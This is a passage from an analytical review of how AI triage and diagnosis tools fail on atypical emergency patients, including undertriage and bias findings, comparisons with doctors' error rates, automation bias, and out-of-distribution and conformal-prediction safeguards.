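Requiring a lettered answer doesn't always help, either. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, three of five models recommended the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in every run when they could answer freely. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had concluded from such results that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but they withdrew that claim after testing the original vignettes.

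Two findings remain, and they are narrower than the original headline. The first is that ChatGPT Health, as it was in January 2026, usually told a patient with worsening asthma and rising carbon dioxide to see a doctor within two days. The replication did not test that product again. The second concerns the asthma patient described by symptoms alone. The six models undertriaged this patient in most responses in every format, and ChatGPT Health did so in 15 of 16. If the physicians' answer is right, models from different companies share this failure, and asking a second model would often not correct it. Not all models fail this way, since the older GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for all 16 variants.

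The physicians' answer is open to dispute. The physician who audited the replication did not think a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses had to go to an emergency department immediately. The original researchers had also kept the emergency label when they removed the objective findings. Without the carbon dioxide or breathing measurements, the description may fit many patients who could safely wait until the next day. If so, a model could not avoid some of these errors using only the information given.

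### Changing a typical case into an atypical one

A stroke and an asthma attack are different diseases, and they also differ in how obvious the emergency is. A better test would keep the disease the same and change only its signs. For the woman with nausea, researchers could write one version with chest pain and one without, and keep her age, history and test results identical. Sending her to the emergency department might be the right answer in both versions.

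The replication comes close to such a test for ketoacidosis. Its new case was much more dramatic than the original, with three days without insulin, vomiting, rapid breathing and fruity-smelling breath. Five models recommended emergency care in all 50 of their free-text answers to this case. When the milder original was described by symptoms alone, at least half of the free-text answers recommended less urgent care. This fits the idea that models recognize an emergency by its dramatic signs. However, the dramatic version also included a home glucose reading of "HIGH", and some of the models and judges were different, so the signs alone may not explain the difference.

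### What one extra detail can do

Some tests added a detail that should not have changed the patient's priority. In the ChatGPT Health study, one such detail was a misleading opinion; a patient might mention, for example, that a friend had said it was nothing serious. This tested for anchoring, the tendency to let an early suggestion sway later judgments.

Where two levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without. Of the 32 answers that shifted after a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. According to the paper's abstract, most shifts were toward less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of 40, barely more than half. Where only C or only D was correct, undertriage was slightly less common with a remark than without, a difference that chance could explain. Anchoring therefore affected borderline cases but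 doesn't explain the missed asthma attacks.

Normal laboratory results had a stronger effect on a separate safety feature, a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. A 27-year-old patient in one vignette had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the patient gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the patient also reported normal results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. In the wider test of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner never appeared for 10.

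*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which Jarrett and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They took real emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Several language models chose which patient to see first. The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. They did this with 18 kinds of detail, for a total of 221,556 comparisons.

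Calling that patient a heavy user of the emergency department turned the choice against them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this label did some harm in every model and dataset. A history of psychiatric emergencies turned the choice against them in up to 9.5%. The harm was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points greater with stigmatizing phrases than with neutral ones for the same idea, such as "an established patient with multiple chronic conditions".

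This is the most direct evidence in these tests that a model can make more errors with complex patients, because people with several chronic illnesses often visit emergency departments. But it concerns how staff describe such patients and does not show that models misread interacting diseases. Rewriting the note could remove part of the effect.

Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. The ChatGPT Health study also found no significant effect of race or sex, although its results were compatible with an undertriage rate from 8 points lower to 14 points higher in Black patients than in white patients. Some older models' ratings did change with such details. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same clinical facts with different demographics. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average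 rating of 2.38 and white men 3.05, on a scale where 1 is most urgent. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant differences.

### Tests on hospital records

Invented cases can show that a failure is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires data from real patients. Five tests used hospital records, and their criteria for a correct answer differed.

| | Model | Correct answer | Results split by |
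|---|---|---|---|
| Nedos and colleagues | Seven models from 2025 | Triage level from emergency physicians | Clinic and admission |
| Narang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Triage level from clinicians; also admission, intensive care and death | Age and gap in urgency |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini and smaller models | Triage level from nurses or an expert panel | Hospital dataset; sex and race in a separate test |
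| Jarrett and colleagues | Several models | Which patient later deteriorated | Added detail |
| Boston diagnosis study | An OpenAI model | The patient's diagnosis | Overall figures only, in press coverage |

None of these splits separates complex patients from simple ones, or typical presentations from atypical ones.

In Thessaloniki, Nedos and colleagues compared the models with the physicians who had triaged 39,375 patients. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek. (The article's abstract and its results table disagree on some of these figures. These come from the table.)

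All seven models leaned toward overtriage on average, but a model can overtriage many people with minor complaints and still undertriage the few who are in danger, as ChatGPT Health did. The article doesn't report undertriage at each triage level. It does report how well Claude Sonnet 4 chose each patient's destination, using a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The model scored 0.87 for eye patients but only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes the most critical cases, and 0.24 for the fast track, which takes the mildest. It sent many patients from both of these groups to internal medicine. Some of these errors may be due to missing vital signs, which staff had not recorded for every patient.

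Lee and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o assigned the most urgent level less often than nurses had. Some models may therefore have a central-tendency bias, even though it explains ChatGPT Health's results poorly. GPT-4o was 79% accurate on teaching cases from the triage handbook, but only 57% accurate on 1,000 real visits. The teaching cases may be easier because they are typical, but they also have more complete descriptions and more reliable answers, and the model may have trained on the handbook, which is public.

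Showing GPT-4o the 40 most similar past patients reduced undertriage from 31.8% to 14.3% in one set of visits, but raised overtriage from 11.4% to 18.4%. In a Korean dataset, the same method increased undertriage from 12.8% to 18.0%. The method presumably helps least with patients who resemble nobody in the records, but the researchers did not report results by how close the matches were.

The clearest cluster in any of these tests involves age. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) used 228,104 visits to two children's hospitals in Northern California. GPT-5-mini read about two children at a time and chose the one who needed care more urgently. Its choice agreed with the urgency levels that clinicians had assigned in 73% of pairs. When the more urgent patient was an infant and the other an adolescent, it agreed in 89%. When the adolescent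 was the more urgent one, it agreed in 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The model gave too much weight to youth, rather than simply being bad at assessing adolescents. When both children were adolescents, it was right in 79% of pairs, its best result for children of the same age group. Clinicians also tend to overtriage younger children, so the levels they assigned are probably biased in the same direction, and the model's true bias may be larger than measured.

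This meets the definition of clustered error, since the sample is large and a hospital could identify the affected patients in advance. But an adolescent with appendicitis is not necessarily complex or atypical. The size of the problem also depends on the standard used to judge the model. Compared with the levels clinicians assigned, the model was at least as good at identifying which child would die within 30 days or stay longer in intensive care, but worse at identifying which would be admitted (85% against 91%). It also had an advantage over a triage nurse, because it was given parts of a note that a clinician had written later in the visit.

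The Boston study, published in *Science*, tested diagnosis instead of triage. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The 55% is the score of the better of two physicians at the triage stage; the other scored 50%. The study had 76 patients, so the model's lead over the better physician was about nine patients. If one in 20 patients had an atypical presentation, the sample would contain about four of them, and the model could have misdiagnosed all four and still scored higher.

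### Do newer models make fewer of these errors?

Newer models seem to have fixed some of the failures. ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5-mini, undertriaged the asthma patient with test results in 13 of 16 responses and the ketoacidosis patient with test results in 5 of 16. The six models in the replication undertriaged neither patient when given the original prompt. The comparison is imperfect because they were tested on only one of the 16 variants, but a fall from 13 of 16 to 0 of 12 is large.

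ChatGPT Health's 33 errors came from three of the four emergency vignettes, while all eight of the newer models' errors with the original prompt came from one vignette.

More recent results suggest the same pattern. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models in July 2026 on 50 low-risk, 50 moderate-risk and 50 high-risk respiratory questions. The patients in the high-risk questions all needed immediate emergency care. Physicians graded the models' free-text answers on a scale that had a level for same-day care, unlike the scale used for ChatGPT Health. The table gives results from the first of two rounds.

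| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage, high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Unacceptable answers, low-risk questions | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| Unacceptable answers, high-risk questions | 22% | 32% | 42% |
| Ratio of high-risk to low-risk | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The best model made the fewest errors at every level of risk, but its errors were the most concentrated in high-risk questions. A patient with a dangerous illness was safer with it than with the others, but a user who judged it by its answers to everyday questions would be the most misled about how it handles emergencies. The ratios are rough, since ChatGPT-5.5's 4% is only two answers. They also compare different companies' products rather than one model as it improves, and the questions varied in risk, not in how typical the presentation was.

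These studies can't establish a trend because they used different cases, scales and definitions of an emergency, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026. To measure progress, researchers would need to test each new model on the same cases, including some that no developer could have trained on, and report errors separately for each kind of patient.

It is also unclear which changes would help. In Thessaloniki, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering agreed with physicians more than the instant version did. Lee and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all. In one exploratory run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two Claude models were slightly less accurate with extended reasoning than without it, mainly because they overtriaged more patients described by symptoms alone. In the same run, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy when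 instructed to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient, compared with 74% on the same cases in free text without that instruction. Because the prompt alone can change accuracy this much, a hospital should retest a tool whenever it rewrites the instructions, even if the model stays the same.

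## Do clinicians catch these errors or make the same ones?

If a tool gives the woman with nausea a low-risk score but a doctor orders an ECG anyway, the error does her little harm. Clinicians can protect patients this way only if they recognize the ones the tool misses, even after seeing its output.

### What doctors miss without AI

In a 2022 review of 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Newman-Toker and colleagues found that the share of patients whose disease goes unrecognized at first varies greatly by disease.

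| Disease | Missed at first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.5% | Pooled studies |
| Stroke | 17% | Pooled studies with little selection bias (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%) |
| Stroke with dizziness or vertigo | About 40% | An estimate the reviewers cite |
| Spinal abscess | 56% | One study, 66 of 119 patients |

The spinal abscess figure is the weakest. The reviewers left that study out of their final analysis because it mixed emergency departments with outpatient clinics. An older study of emergency departments alone found a higher rate, 47 of 63 patients, but more than half of its cases probably predate the period under review. Doctors generally miss rarer diseases more often. Heart attack is the clear exception, since doctors miss it much less often than its frequency would suggest.

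The 1.5% mostly covers patients whom doctors sent home. In one study that the reviewers cite, 25.6% of patients hospitalized with a heart attack had first gone to a ward with another kind of diagnosis. If a doctor admits the woman with nausea for a stomach complaint and ward staff find her heart attack, the 1.5% does not include her.

A low average miss rate can also hide a high rate in a small group of patients. In Altstidl and colleagues' series, 6.9% of heart attack patients had neither chest discomfort nor breathlessness. If the same share applied here and all the missed heart attacks were in that group, doctors would be missing about 22% of those patients. The real figure is probably lower, but the reviewers found that doctors misdiagnosed heart attacks less often in patients with chest pain.

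Atypical or non-specific symptoms were the strongest and most consistent predictor of a missed diagnosis across the diseases in the review. Doctors were more likely to miss appendicitis in patients without abdominal pain, and testicular torsion in boys who reported only abdominal symptoms. The odds of a missed stroke were 14 times as high in patients with dizziness as in those with weakness or another motor symptom. Doctors are also more likely to miss a disease that is unexpected at the patient's age. Patients aged 18 to 44 who were hospitalized for a stroke were 6.7 times as likely as those over 75 to have had an earlier visit at which doctors apparently missed the warning signs.

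One of the better studies, by Hautz and colleagues, followed 755 consecutive patients admitted through a Swiss emergency department. The odds of a wrong diagnosis were about three times as high when the emergency doctor had noted that the patient's presentation was atypical for the diagnosis given. No other factor, including the patient's age, crowding and the doctor's confidence, predicted error. The wrong diagnosis may itself explain part of this association, since a misdiagnosed patient will naturally seem atypical for the diagnosis given. Even so, a doctor who notices a poor fit has a useful warning that the diagnosis may be wrong.

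The evidence on complex patients is much thinner. Researchers have often studied how coexisting illness affects survival, but seldom how it affects diagnosis. The exception is severe trauma, where coexisting illness tended to raise the risk of missing a second problem. In one group of 192 patients with multiple injuries, 11 had also had a stroke, and the trauma team initially missed all 11 strokes. In another study, hospital staff listed 615 causes for 214 diagnostic errors, naming an atypical presentation 33 times and a complicated medical history 19 times. Those are small shares, although staff may not recognize an atypical presentation even afterwards.

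Severity usually has the opposite effect. Doctors miss mild strokes and early sepsis more often than severe cases, because severe disease is more obvious. Studies that ignore this can make a missed diagnosis look beneficial, since the patients doctors missed were less ill to begin with.

### The dispute over the estimates

The review by Newman-Toker and colleagues caused an uproar by estimating that doctors make a diagnostic error in 5.7% of emergency visits, or more than 7 million a year in the United States, and that about 250,000 patients die as a result.

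The 5.7% error rate combines data from two hospitals. At one, in Spain, reviewers found errors in 20% of patients who returned within 72 hours and 4% of those who did not. Few patients returned, so the overall rate for people sent home was about 4.1%. At the other, the hospital in Hautz's study, the final diagnosis differed meaningfully from the emergency department's in 12.3% of admitted patients. The estimate of deaths starts from a Canadian study in which one of 503 patients died after a delayed diagnosis.

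Nine emergency medicine organizations objected to the AHRQ report in EMRA's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They wrote that Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine until 2011 and that Switzerland still had none. They also rejected the report's definition of an error, because an emergency doctor's job is to stabilize patients and find immediate threats to life, and the first diagnosis is often provisional. If ward doctors reach a different diagnosis after three days of tests, the emergency doctor did not necessarily make a mistake. The organizations also objected to the use of malpractice claims, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and frame them around individual failings.

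The single death drew the most criticism. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or between 6,500 and 1.4 million American deaths a year. The reviewers had called that interval implausibly wide and substituted a range of 0.1% to 0.4%. One expert who read the draft called the national extrapolation a "fatal flaw". Hardeep Singh, who has studied diagnostic error since 2005, accused the reviewers of cherry-picking, though he considers such errors a serious problem. Mark Graber, another specialist in the field who peer-reviewed the study, thought the reviewers had been honest about how few studies they had.

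The reviewers defended the death rate in a letter that Freeman quotes in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*. They said they had checked the rate against other data, and that it implies diagnostic error causes 6.7% of deaths after emergency visits, in line with autopsy studies. The check is reasonable but loose, because it divides the 0.2% by a 3% death rate from Denmark, then compares the result with autopsy estimates for hospital deaths in general. It makes the figure plausible, but the estimate remains imprecise because it is based on one death.

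In a statement to emergency physicians, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) wrote that the error rates were similar to those in other kinds of care and that a rate of only 5.7% was a credit to physicians' skill. They accepted that the existing studies were imperfect. Another reviewer, the emergency physician Susan Peterson, called the lack of American studies "a huge gap in the literature" (Advisory Board, 2022). The agency's report has errata and an addendum from August 2023; the figures here are from the original edition.

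Meetings where doctors review bad outcomes can discuss only the errors that come to light, and in the Spanish data, about 96% of the errors were in patients who did not come back. This weakens an objection from Jeremiah Schuur, a patient safety expert, who told ACEP Now that the 5.7% would mean about one missed diagnosis per shift, which didn't match what he had seen at those meetings.

The national totals are too uncertain to serve as a baseline for judging AI. The differences between kinds of patient are better supported, since they recur across many diseases and 28 of the 50 stroke studies were American. The objection about provisional diagnoses applies to Hautz's result, but not to a stroke patient whom doctors send home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness.

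### The same kind of patient, or the same patient?

Doctors and AI systems seem to fail on similar kinds of patients. Doctors miss strokes in young adults, and Epic's sepsis model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases in people under 34. Doctors also miss disease in patients who do not look very ill, as ChatGPT Health did. This doesn't establish that they miss the same individuals, which determines whether one can correct the other.

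Suppose 100 patients have a heart attack without chest pain. The AI misses 40 of them, and clinicians working alone miss 30.

| | If errors are independent | If they overlap fully |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 12 | 30 |
| Only the AI misses | 28 | 10 |
| Only the clinicians miss | 18 | 0 |
| Neither misses | 42 | 60 |

If the errors are independent, clinicians catch 28 of the AI's 40 misses, and the AI catches 18 of the clinicians' 30. If the errors overlap fully, clinicians still catch 10 of the AI's misses, but the AI catches none of theirs, so buying the tool would do nothing for these patients even though it recognizes 60% of them. In principle, the AI and the clinicians could also miss entirely different patients, and together they would then miss nobody.

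The overall miss rates of the AI and the clinicians are not enough to calculate how many patients both will miss. Suppose 10,000 patients have heart attacks, and 500 of them are atypical and are missed at the rates above. Among the other 9,500, the AI misses 3% and clinicians miss 10%. Overall, the AI misses 4.85% and clinicians miss 11%, so if their errors were independent across all patients, both would miss about 53 patients. If the errors are independent only within each group, both miss about 89, of whom 60 are atypical. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, the errors coincide more often than they would if they were independent across all patients.

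Whether doctors and an AI tool make the same error should depend partly on its cause. In the study of 214 errors, faulty information gathering made up 10% of the listed causes. If nobody asks about the woman's jaw pain, it is missing from the record that the tool reads, and both the doctor and the tool may miss her diagnosis. High workload made up 11% of causes, and doctors also miss more diagnoses during off hours. A program works the same way at 3 a.m. as at noon, so it could catch errors that come from haste or fatigue. But if it learned from records in which patients whose diagnoses were missed appear as healthy, it can learn to miss the same kinds of patients.

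To measure overlap, researchers should test the model and the clinician on the same patients, establish the true diagnosis independently, and count the four outcomes in the table separately for typical and atypical cases. Total scores don't show how many errors the two share. In the Boston comparison of an OpenAI model with physicians, for example, the model and the better physician could both have been wrong about anywhere from 0 to 25 of the 76 patients, based on the reported totals.

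At Mount Sinai, adding nurses' predictions of who would need admission to a model's own predictions did not make the forecasts significantly more accurate, Becker's Hospital Review reports. This could mean that nurses and the model make the same errors, but it can also happen when their errors are independent. If both give only a yes or no, the best policy when they disagree is to follow whichever is usually more accurate, so the other's prediction never changes the forecast. Nurses could improve the forecasts if they said how sure they were, or if the model's estimate was close to 50%. Predicting admission is also a different task from recognizing a disease, since a patient can need a bed for an obvious reason.

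### What human second readers catch

Newman-Toker and colleagues describe studies of second opinions that followed the same patients from one doctor to the next. These studies give some idea of how much two doctors' errors can overlap.

In a Swiss stroke registry, emergency doctors initially missed 43 strokes. Neurologists saw 33 of those patients without having heard that anyone suspected a stroke, and they missed 19 of the 33 strokes (58%). In another study, neurologists missed 9% of the strokes they saw. At that rate, they would have missed about three of the 33 if their errors were independent of the emergency doctors' errors.

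The two studies covered different hospitals, so the comparison is rough. The neurologists in the registry may also have done worse because their emergency colleagues had already suggested another diagnosis. But the gap is large, and the registry probably understates the overlap because it included only patients who reached a stroke unit or intensive care. A stroke that both doctors missed and nobody later discovered could not appear in it.

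Doctors who review a diagnosis can also introduce errors. Neurologists in the same registry rejected a correct suspicion of stroke in four cases. Another Swiss study followed patients admitted with non-specific symptoms, the group in which emergency diagnoses are least reliable. Ward doctors corrected 9% of the emergency department's diagnoses but changed another 4% from right to wrong.

A second reader with better information can catch far more errors. In a randomized trial of patients with dizziness, the emergency team correctly diagnosed only 9 of 68 patients with benign inner-ear disorders, despite having brain scans and consultations. A specialist who had only a brief history and recordings of the patients' eye movements correctly diagnosed 50. Even if the team also missed all 18 patients the specialist missed, the specialist correctly diagnosed 41 of the 59 patients the team got wrong.

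The result comes from harmless conditions and an expert in a narrow field, so it is weak evidence about heart attacks. Still, it suggests that hospitals should ask what information an AI system adds. A program that uses only information the triage nurse already has will probably add less than one that analyses the ECG.

### When the tool's answer changes the doctor's mind

The 12 joint misses in the example are a best case, in which clinicians form their own opinion and a concern raised by either the clinician or the tool leads to the right diagnosis. In practice, a clinician usually sees the tool's answer before deciding. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer even when other evidence contradicts it, can then remove the protection of independent judgment.

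Let *r* be the probability that a clinician who would have recognized the disease drops the idea after the tool wrongly gives a low risk. Let *s* be the probability that a clinician who would have missed it changes course after a correct alarm. With independent errors, the expected number of misses in the 100 atypical patients is:

misses = 12 + 28*r* + 18(1 − *s*)

If the tool never sways the clinicians, this gives 30, the same as their number without it. If it sways them half the time in either direction, the result is 12 + 14 + 9, or 35. The clinicians then do worse with the tool than without it, even though they ignore half of its bad advice.

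The same habit helps typical patients because the tool is rarely wrong about them. The figures below are also invented and show misses per 100 patients with the disease.

| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 | 40 |
| Clinicians alone | 10 | 30 |
| Clinicians swayed by the AI half the time | 6.5 | 35 |

If 5% of patients are atypical, the overall miss rate falls from 11% to 7.9%. The tool would appear helpful in a trial, and on average it would be, but five more of every 100 atypical patients would go home undiagnosed or wait too long.

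Advice reduces misses only if *s* times the number of patients only the AI identifies is greater than *r* times the number only the clinician identifies. For atypical patients in the example, those numbers are 18 and 28, so clinicians must respond considerably more to alarms than to reassurance. If they act on 80% of correct alarms and accept 20% of false reassurances, misses fall to about 21. If the errors overlap fully, there are no patients whom only the AI identifies, so its advice can only increase misses.

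A hospital might therefore hide low scores and show clinicians only the alarms. This should reduce *r*, but not to zero, because a nurse who knows the program is running may take the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

Measuring *r* requires a randomized trial in which some clinicians see a tool's wrong answer and others assess the same patient without it. *r* is probably higher for the woman with nausea than for a man clutching his chest, so a trial that plants false low-risk scores only in obvious cases will find little automation bias. The trial needs to use errors the tool actually made and include enough atypical patients to report their results separately.

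Newman-Toker and colleagues describe a randomized trial that tested related advice in patients with low-risk chest pain. Some of the patients and their doctors received a printout estimating the risk of acute coronary syndrome. Doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in none of these patients, compared with 0.5% of the others. The reassuring estimates evidently did not cause many missed heart attacks. But every patient had chest pain, the symptom most likely to make a doctor consider the heart, and misses were too rare in both groups for the trial to detect a small effect.

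### Evidence that tools help clinicians

An implementation study by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues was more favourable to AI in routine use, finding that nurses identified critically ill patients more accurately with an AI-informed triage tool. This result is more relevant to hospitals than one comparing nurses with a model, because the nurses made their decisions with the tool's advice in front of them. Any automation bias did not cancel the overall benefit.

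The overall gain could still hide a loss among atypical patients. To rule this out, researchers would have to report sensitivity by presentation, for example in heart attack patients with and without chest pain.

Taylor is also the last author of *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), which examined triage equity after several sites adopted such a tool. Three of its seven authors list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, so replication by a group without commercial ties would be valuable.

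Reducing the role of human judgment may also help patients whom doctors tend to treat late. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite a study of alerts sent to the hospital before the patient arrived, for one severe type of heart attack. When physicians were involved in the decision to send an alert, women and people over 75 waited longer for treatment. When a system alerted the hospital without physicians, the delay for older patients disappeared and the delay for women shrank.

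Older people and women are among the patients more likely to have a heart attack without the usual symptoms, so this is a benefit one would hope for from AI. This type of heart attack usually shows on the ECG, so the system can detect it even if the patient feels only nausea, but it would not help a patient whose ECG looked normal or who never had one. The study also looked only at delays in treatment, not missed diagnoses.

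## Can the system tell when a patient is unlike its training data?

The woman with nausea would be safer if her low score came with a warning that the tool may be unreliable for patients like her. Developers can produce such a warning by measuring how far a patient's record lies from the training data, having the model list several possible diagnoses, or letting it decline to answer. But all these methods rely on the record, and hers looks like that of someone with indigestion, so they may not flag her.

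### Measuring how unusual a record is

Out-of-distribution detection gives every record a novelty score and flags those above a threshold. The simplest scores measure distance, for example to the most similar patients in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for measurements that usually rise and fall together. Suppose that temperature and pulse have a correlation of 0.6. If a patient's temperature is *a* standard deviations above average and their pulse is *b* standard deviations above average, then:

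distance² = (*a*² − 1.2*ab* + *b*²) / 0.64

A feverish patient whose temperature and pulse are both 2 standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.2. If a beta-blocker keeps an equally feverish patient's pulse 1 standard deviation below average, the distance is 3.4. The second patient's distance is larger, even though the pulse is closer to average, because a slow pulse is unusual in someone with a fever. If the woman with nausea has an average temperature and pulse, her distance is zero.

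Other detectors estimate how common each kind of record is in the training data, known as its density, and flag rare ones. A third approach trains several models and flags patients for whom their predictions differ. A detector can also use a single model's confidence, the highest probability the model assigns to any answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reported that correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers or answers about unfamiliar inputs.

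In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná tested 24 detectors of unfamiliar patients using two intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV. The table gives the best AUROC that any detector achieved.

| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One database | The other database | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First admitted to a cardiac unit | First admitted to another unit | Not tested | 0.80 |
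| White | Other ethnicities | 0.61 | Not tested |
| Over 70 | 70 or under | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The best detectors flagged patients from another database almost perfectly, but no detector trained on patients over 70 did much better than chance at flagging younger ones. The researchers suggest that the records of such groups may overlap heavily. But overlap doesn't explain every miss, since the best AUROC was still only 0.84 in eICU and 0.78 in MIMIC-IV when they multiplied a single measurement by ten.

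Model confidence was sometimes worse than chance at identifying patients unlike the training data. One type of neural network trained on MIMIC-IV was usually more confident about patients from the other database than about MIMIC-IV patients, which gave an AUROC of 0.13.

Detectors may do better with a new disease. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues tested detectors on records from an intensive care unit in Amsterdam, and the best one recognized COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90. But when trained on patients' last day in intensive care, the same type of detector also recognized patients four or five days from discharge almost perfectly. The best detector may therefore have flagged some COVID-19 patients because they were very ill rather than because their disease was new.

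### Unusual records and wrong answers

A hospital needs to find the patients the model gets wrong, who may not be the ones with unusual records. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with photographs. Brightening the images lowered a model's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged exactly the brightened images would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one and miss every error on the original images.

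*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common detectors confuse two things, a model's uncertainty about an input and the input's distance from the training data, with whether the input comes from a different population. Li, Lu and colleagues find that larger models and more data do not remove the problem.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model with a built-in detector for unfamiliar records. The detector compares each new record with two reference collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the record doesn't sufficiently resemble either collection, COMPOSER labels it indeterminate and gives no risk score. In emergency departments, it rejected 13.6% to 16.1% of records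 from periods without sepsis and 6.5% to 9.9% of those from periods with it. In an outside hospital's emergency department, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler network, although the two models also differed in other ways.

COMPOSER still raised no alarm for 4.4% to 9.5% of emergency patients with sepsis. The detector typically rejected every record from the relevant period for only about 1.1% of patients with sepsis. For most of the missed patients, then, it accepted at least one record as similar to the training data, but the model gave a low score.

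Disagreement between models has a similar weakness, because models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, three kinds of network failed on the same scans from outside hospitals.

### Sets of diagnoses

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set that contains the true one at a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It can be added to any model that gives probabilities:

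1. Take past patients whose diagnosis is known and on whom the model did not train, say 999 of them.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means the model did not expect that diagnosis.
3. Sort the results and find the 900th smallest. The rank is 90% of the number of patients plus one, rounded up if necessary. Suppose the value there is 0.85.
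4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a result of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If new patients come from the same population as the 999, the list will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce longer lists.

Suppose the model gives the woman with nausea a 70% probability of indigestion, 20% of gallstones and 3% of a heart attack. Her list contains indigestion and gallstones. The guarantee allows this because the 90% is an average over all patients. If lists are correct for 92% of typical patients and 52% of the 5% who are atypical, overall coverage is:

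0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The guarantee still holds even though nearly half of the atypical patients get a list that omits their disease. The guarantee also depends on recorded diagnoses, so if a hospital recorded a missed heart attack as indigestion, a list with only indigestion would count as correct.

Coverage can fall when a system is used on different patients. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, it dropped from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from another dataset. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, four conformal methods set to 95% coverage reached at most 85.3% in a new group of patients.

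A hospital can detect that its data have shifted without knowing how much coverage its predictions will lose. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight business prediction tasks during the pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points.

Conformal prediction can still catch many errors when new data differ from the training data. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, an ordinary model misclassified 129 of 789 lymphoma samples from an outside dataset, and the conformal version flagged 112 of those 129 as uncertain.

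### Coverage within groups

Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that no method can guarantee the 90% for every kind of patient with usefully short lists unless it makes assumptions about the data. A hospital can instead calculate a separate threshold for each of a few groups, but it needs enough past patients in each.

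Each group needs at least nine patients for 90% coverage. With fewer, the rank in step 3 is higher than the number of patients, so the list has to include every diagnosis. The coverage a group actually gets has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points with nine patients, about 3 points with 100, and about 1 point with 1,000. At the 6.9% rate in Altstidl and colleagues' series, a hospital would need records of about 1,450 heart attacks to find 100 with neither chest discomfort nor breathlessness.

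The choice of groups matters as much as their size. Suppose 1,000 patients have nausea without chest pain, and 20 of them are having heart attacks. A 90% guarantee for this group allows 100 lists to omit the correct diagnosis, and those could include the lists of all 20 heart attack patients. If the hospital calibrates by diagnosis instead, 90% of all heart attack patients will get a list that includes heart attack, but the other 10% could include every heart attack patient without chest pain.

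To protect the 20, the hospital must set the threshold for patients without chest pain using only past heart attacks without chest pain. If nothing in the record separates the 20 from the other 980, about 90% of the 1,000 lists will then include heart attack. This amounts to recommending an ECG for nearly everyone with nausea, which may be good advice but is a policy a hospital could adopt without a model.

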